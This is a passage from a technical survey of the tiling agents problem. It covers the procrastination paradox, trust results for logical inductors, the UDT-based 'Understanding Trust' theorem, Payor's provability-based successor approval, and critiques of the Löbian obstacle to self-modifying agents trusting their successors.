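Each theory in Fallenstein's chain is weaker than the one before, since it cannot prove its own consistency. But from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength.

### The same failure with probabilities and oracles

Christiano's self-describing assignment and reflective oracles both let an endless sequence of agents trust one another without contradiction. Neither makes anyone press the button.

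Suppose all the agents share a coherent assignment P that satisfies the outer reflection principle. Let Eₙ be the sentence "some agent after day n presses the button", and suppose the agent on day n presses it exactly when P(Eₙ) < 1.

1. Suppose P(Eₙ) is below 1. Since Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, P(Eₙ₊₁) is below 1 as well.
2. By the outer principle, P is certain that Pr(Eₙ₊₁) is below 1, and therefore that the agent on day n+1 presses.
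3. P is then certain of Eₙ, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Eₙ) is 1 for every n. Every agent is certain that a later one will press, and if they act on their actual probabilities, none presses. The same argument applies to a lower threshold. If the agents press only when the probability is below 0.99, then P(Eₙ) is always at least 0.99.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives the version for oracles. A program Aₙ decides whether the agent on day n presses. A second program, Bₙ, predicts whether that agent or any later one presses. It outputs 1 with exactly the probability that Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1. Agent n asks the oracle whether Bₙ₊₁ has any chance of not outputting 1. If it does, the oracle must answer yes, and the agent presses. Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer.

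As before, every Bₙ must output 1 with probability 1, but this doesn't constrain the agents' choices. The oracle can always answer yes, so that every agent presses, but it can also always answer no, so that every prediction agrees with the next one and no agent presses. The agents can procrastinate because the oracle is free to give any answer in borderline cases, the same freedom that lets it avoid a contradiction with the liar program.

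Trust based on a reflective oracle has another limitation. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski points out that agents with such an oracle can look ahead to the output of any computation, including their successors' decisions. An agent can easily trust successors whose every action it can foresee, so this trust does not achieve Vingean reflection.

Fallenstein proposed a repair that restricts the agents' goals so that sufficiently late actions have only a small effect on the total value. For example, if pressing on day n is worth 1/2ⁿ, each day of delay halves the reward, and never pressing is only slightly worse than pressing very late. One participant in the discussion was unsure that our own goals are like this. Could a wonderful civilisation that eventually died be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely, if it lived long enough?

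Another fix is to make sure the chain of handovers ends. A reader noted that the agents' argument has an inductive step but no base case. The agents could carry a counter that starts at 30 and falls by one each time an agent leaves the button to its successor, and the agent that finds it at 0 would have to press the button. But this allows only 30 handovers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a similar limit for self-improving AI systems by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

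Some readers found the paradox hard to take seriously because nobody can pass a task on infinitely many times. The usual reply is that a person sees at once that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so the formal theories fail to capture something about human reasoning. The paradox also matters for shorter chains, because every agent can have a valid argument for relying on the next one, and no single day's observations will reveal that the trust is misplaced.

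### Handing over to another program for a few days

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors covers only one market's later prices. An agent that might rewrite itself also has to compare its own future choices with those of other programs. Demski credits the one limited result on such comparisons for logical inductors to Sam Eisenstat.

In Eisenstat's setting, an agent takes one of two actions each day. A computable function gives the value of the whole infinite sequence of actions, and later actions matter less and less, as in Fallenstein's proposal. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the value of each action, assuming it will make its own choices from then on, and takes the one with the higher estimate. Would it rather let another program, B, choose for the next three days, Monday to Wednesday?

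1. Suppose B has chosen on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday, the agent would choose an action that it then considers at least as good as B's. Its present estimates agree with the estimates it expects to have on Wednesday, so it already prefers to make Wednesday's choice itself.
2. Given that it will choose on Wednesday, the same reasoning applies to Tuesday.
3. Given that it will choose on both of those days, the same reasoning applies to Monday.

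So three days of B's choices are no better than none. The result holds in the limit. For any fixed k, the gain the agent expects from handing over to B for k days tends to zero or becomes negative, even after rescaling to allow for the shrinking importance of late actions.

The proof needs several extra assumptions, and each marks a problem for trust in general:

- **Competence after an unfamiliar past.** On Wednesday, the agent would be looking back on two days of B's choices, which it has never actually followed. The proof assumes that it would still value "whatever I do now" as highly as the best specific action. An inductor learns from what happens, so it may never correct its mistakes about situations that do not occur. This is especially serious for the effects of rewriting its own code.
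- **An environment that does not punish the agent's way of choosing.** In matching pennies against a perfect predictor, the agent may expect ½ from heads and ½ from tails but 0 from "whatever I choose". It then has a reason to let another program choose.
- **A predictable alternative.** The inductor must be able to write out B's actions in advance. The proof fails if those actions depend on the inductor's future prices, and it is of little use if B reacts to a complicated world. The agent therefore trusts itself only over programs that it can already simulate.
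- **A complete memory.** The traders need a list of the agent's past actions to find the sentences about its situation. If the future agent has forgotten something the present agent knows, its opinion is no longer a reliable guide.

The number of days k must also stay fixed, because small errors accumulate. Suppose the agent's error per step of the argument is 1/√n on day n. On day 10,000 this is 0.01, so ten steps could add up to an error of 0.1, but 10,000 steps could add up to 100, when the best possible outcome is worth only 1. Waiting until the error per step is smaller does not help if the plan gets longer at the same rate. Similarly, a swimmer may be sure that steady swimming would get them to a distant island, but stay ashore because they slightly doubt, at every stroke, that they would keep going.

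Even without these problems, convergence in the limit would not justify trust in a particular successor. An agent builds that successor on a specific day, and no theorem about logical inductors guarantees good estimates on any specific day.

A later attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, looks only one step ahead, which may prevent errors from accumulating. Each agent chooses an action and the program that will run next. The central idea is that an agent doesn't need to become a different program if it can compute that program's next move and copy it. Suppose the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers but another program knows. The agent can dance correctly without changing if it can compute the other program's next step. Otherwise, it has a good reason to become that program.

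The proof also assumes that the environment is fair, that "whatever I do" has the same expected value as the action the agent actually takes, and that today's conditional expectations match the ones the agent expects to have tomorrow. A reader objected that the last assumption fails for sentences the theory never settles. The post's author replied that it was needed only for facts settled by the next day, but became less confident of it during the discussion. The proof relies on exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent explores at random, because an exploring agent does not always take the best action. Yet without exploration, expectations about untried actions become unreliable. The author did not know whether such an agent would ever press the button.

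### Agents that maximise expected utility

In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the power to modify that self, it would not prefer to do so. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. This definition of trust can also apply to a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, or to an AI system that people may want to correct.

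Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent responds to each situation as it would have wanted to commit to responding before learning which situation it would face. In version 1.1, it chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose a policy with the same behaviour and no modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses every response, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

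Version 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is 90% likely to press red, it expects $4.50 from red and only $1 from green, so it presses red. The agent would willingly modify its other self to press green.

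The main theorem for version 1.0 rules out such cases by assumption. It also limits each modification to forcing one later choice, which may not itself be a modification. In the case of the button that someone must press eventually, suppose today's agent could rewire itself so that it has to press tomorrow. The proof shows that it gains nothing by doing so:

1. *Fine-grained fairness.* Rewiring has the same expected value as only pretending to rewire and then pressing tomorrow anyway. It is therefore no better than the best possible pair of choices for today and tomorrow.
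2. *Faith in joint argmax.* Suppose tomorrow's self will make the choice that belongs to the best pair, whatever that choice is. With the right choice today, the agent then expects at least the value of the best pair.
3. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the choice tomorrow's self will consider best is the one that belongs to the best pair.
4. *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that tomorrow's self will make the choice it considers best.

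Leaving its future self unchanged is therefore at least as good for the agent as modifying it. The agent doesn't have to predict its later choice, so the result meets the standard of Vingean reflection.

Demski and colleagues consider the second assumption very strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also uses expectations about expectations, which require a theory of self-referential probability. Christiano's theory would work, but it is not computable. Demski and colleagues also expect some limits on self-modification to remain even with better theorems, because an agent cannot learn whether a permanent change was good if its consequences never end.

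The theorem also proves less than the everyday meaning of "trust" suggests. It shows that the agent expects no benefit from changing its later self, not that the later self will achieve the goal. The procrastinating agents would also expect no benefit from such a change, since each is certain that a later one will press the button.

In the January 2026 post *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its own computation.

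### Misjudging a later choice

The assumption that an agent knows the value of its next move need not hold exactly. An unsigned working note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent's estimate fall short by up to ε. Because the proof uses that assumption only once and the other steps are exact, the agent then prefers modifying itself to leaving itself alone by at most ε. If the steps on coordination and on the decision procedure also have errors, the bound is the sum of the three errors. With errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, modification can look better by at most 0.04.

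The additive argument is short and easy to check. The note's larger claim, that the errors shrink with experience, depends on much more. The note models the agent as a BRIA that gets its probabilities from a version of a logical inductor. The claim also requires either that the agent's choices in different situations are suitably related or that the agent tries every combination of choices infinitely often. Until someone works through these conditions, the claim is best treated as a lead to follow up.

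Even if the proof is correct, the errors tend to zero only on average. An agent could make a large mistake on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and its average error would still tend to zero. It might decide whether to rewrite itself on one of those days. The proof also assumes that the agent and its modified self use the same inductor. The note leaves open what happens when a successor has its own inductor, which is the usual situation when one agent builds another.

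### Proving that a proof will exist

Some designs let a program change itself only when it has a proof that the change is good. One example is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this safeguard a proof-carrying gate. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor showed that a program with such a gate can approve a copy of itself if we define a good successor differently.

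In Payor's example, someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. We want the program and every chain of successors that follows from it to accept the chocolate, and it is natural to call a program good if this holds. Suppose the first program accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor when a theory T proves that the successor is good.

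This bot cannot approve itself. To prove that the bot is good, T would have to prove that any program T proves good really is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, this means proving that T never proves the false statement that the program is good, and so that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it is inconsistent.

Payor's new definition asks for less:

a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good

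The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about provability, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a definition exists. The new bot accepts the chocolate and exactly those successors that T proves good in this sense. To show that this bot is good, T must prove that every successor it accepts is provably good. T can prove this from the bot's construction, so the bot accepts itself.

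T never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. But we have to assume, from outside T, that T is sound to conclude that every later program takes the chocolate. If the new bot is good and accepts a successor, T proves that the successor is good. We need that assumption to infer from the proof that the successor really is good and takes the chocolate.

The new bot also accepts the first bot and every successor the first bot would accept. It rejects a bot that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of goodness exists, because it cannot infer "there is a proof" from "T proves that there is a proof". Payor calls the method brittle because it works by adding one extra layer of provability in the right place, and notes that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier. One reader worried that the self-referential definition would have many solutions, so that the bot would trust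 only copies that used the same one. They withdrew the objection because all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

The method does not solve the button problem. Every program in the chain must accept chocolate, but only one agent has to press the button. The corresponding definition would call an agent good if it presses the button or leaves it to a provably good successor. An agent that always leaves the button to an exact copy of itself is then good exactly when T proves that it is good. Henkin asked about sentences of this kind, and T proves them by Löb's theorem. T therefore proves that an agent that never presses the button is good. T can still be sound, because the agent does meet the definition, but the definition does not guarantee that any agent in the chain will press the button.

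### Whether the obstacle is the right problem

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes the assumption, shared by all the proof-based approaches, that an agent needs some formal guarantee about its successor's reasoning. It starts from the fact that a formal system only manipulates symbols. Whether the system's conclusions are true depends on what the symbols stand for, and nothing inside the system can settle that. A chess program written without the castling rule may reason correctly by its own rules and still reach false conclusions about the game. No agent can prove that its reasoning fits the world, and people do not need such a proof before they act.

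The essay concludes that an agent should hold its belief in a logic's soundness outside that logic, test the belief by experience, and revise it when it fails. An agent that believes its own proofs in a logic L has the same reason to believe anyone else's proofs in L. It can therefore delegate work to a more powerful successor, which removes the obstacle.

A commenter replied that the belief must be either "L is sound" or "L together with this belief is sound". The first is harmless but covers only successors that rely on L alone. The second makes the system inconsistent if added as an axiom. The essay's author answered that a successor needs only L, since what matters is whether its proofs in L are correct.

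That answer works for a single handover. But if the successor wants to build its own successor, it must believe that L is sound. It then no longer relies on L alone, so the first agent needs a further belief to approve it. Each additional handover requires another level of belief, much as each handover of the button uses up one unit of the counter.

The commenter also asked what the proposed agent would do differently. If the belief does not affect which successors the agent approves, the agent behaves as it did before. If it does, we need to know the rules the belief follows, which may lead back to Löb's theorem. Calling trust a belief is not enough to avoid this. Ahrenbach shows that the obstacle also affects standard logics of knowledge, such as S4 and S5, once agents can form self-referential sentences. The essay is right that evidence must enter somewhere, but it does not describe an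 agent that can use it to approve a long chain of successors.

Demski, who has worked on the problem for years, has also lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling, but for different reasons. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski argues that results about probability can be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Proving safety properties of a whole system also seems better to Demski than proving that each action is safe. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but would prefer to use Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem.

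A reader of Payor's post suggested that each agent should have to prove only that its successor is very likely to be safe, with a risk of failure that shrinks at each step. If the risk is 1% at the first handover and halves each time, the chance that an endless chain never fails is above 98%. Payor replied by asking why we should trust the probabilities. Logical induction is the best computable answer Payor knows of, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

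An agent may also be able to manage with less trust in its successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing a successor to prove theorems but not to act. The original agent can then consider the successor's conclusions one at a time instead of approving all its future judgments in advance. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Similarly, a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* proposed keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the system it trains becomes more powerful, so that the system never has to approve a complete redesign. Demski replied that if we do not understand what such an algorithm produces, we cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A proof about what the algorithm eventually converges to would not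 be enough, because interesting learning systems would take too long to converge.
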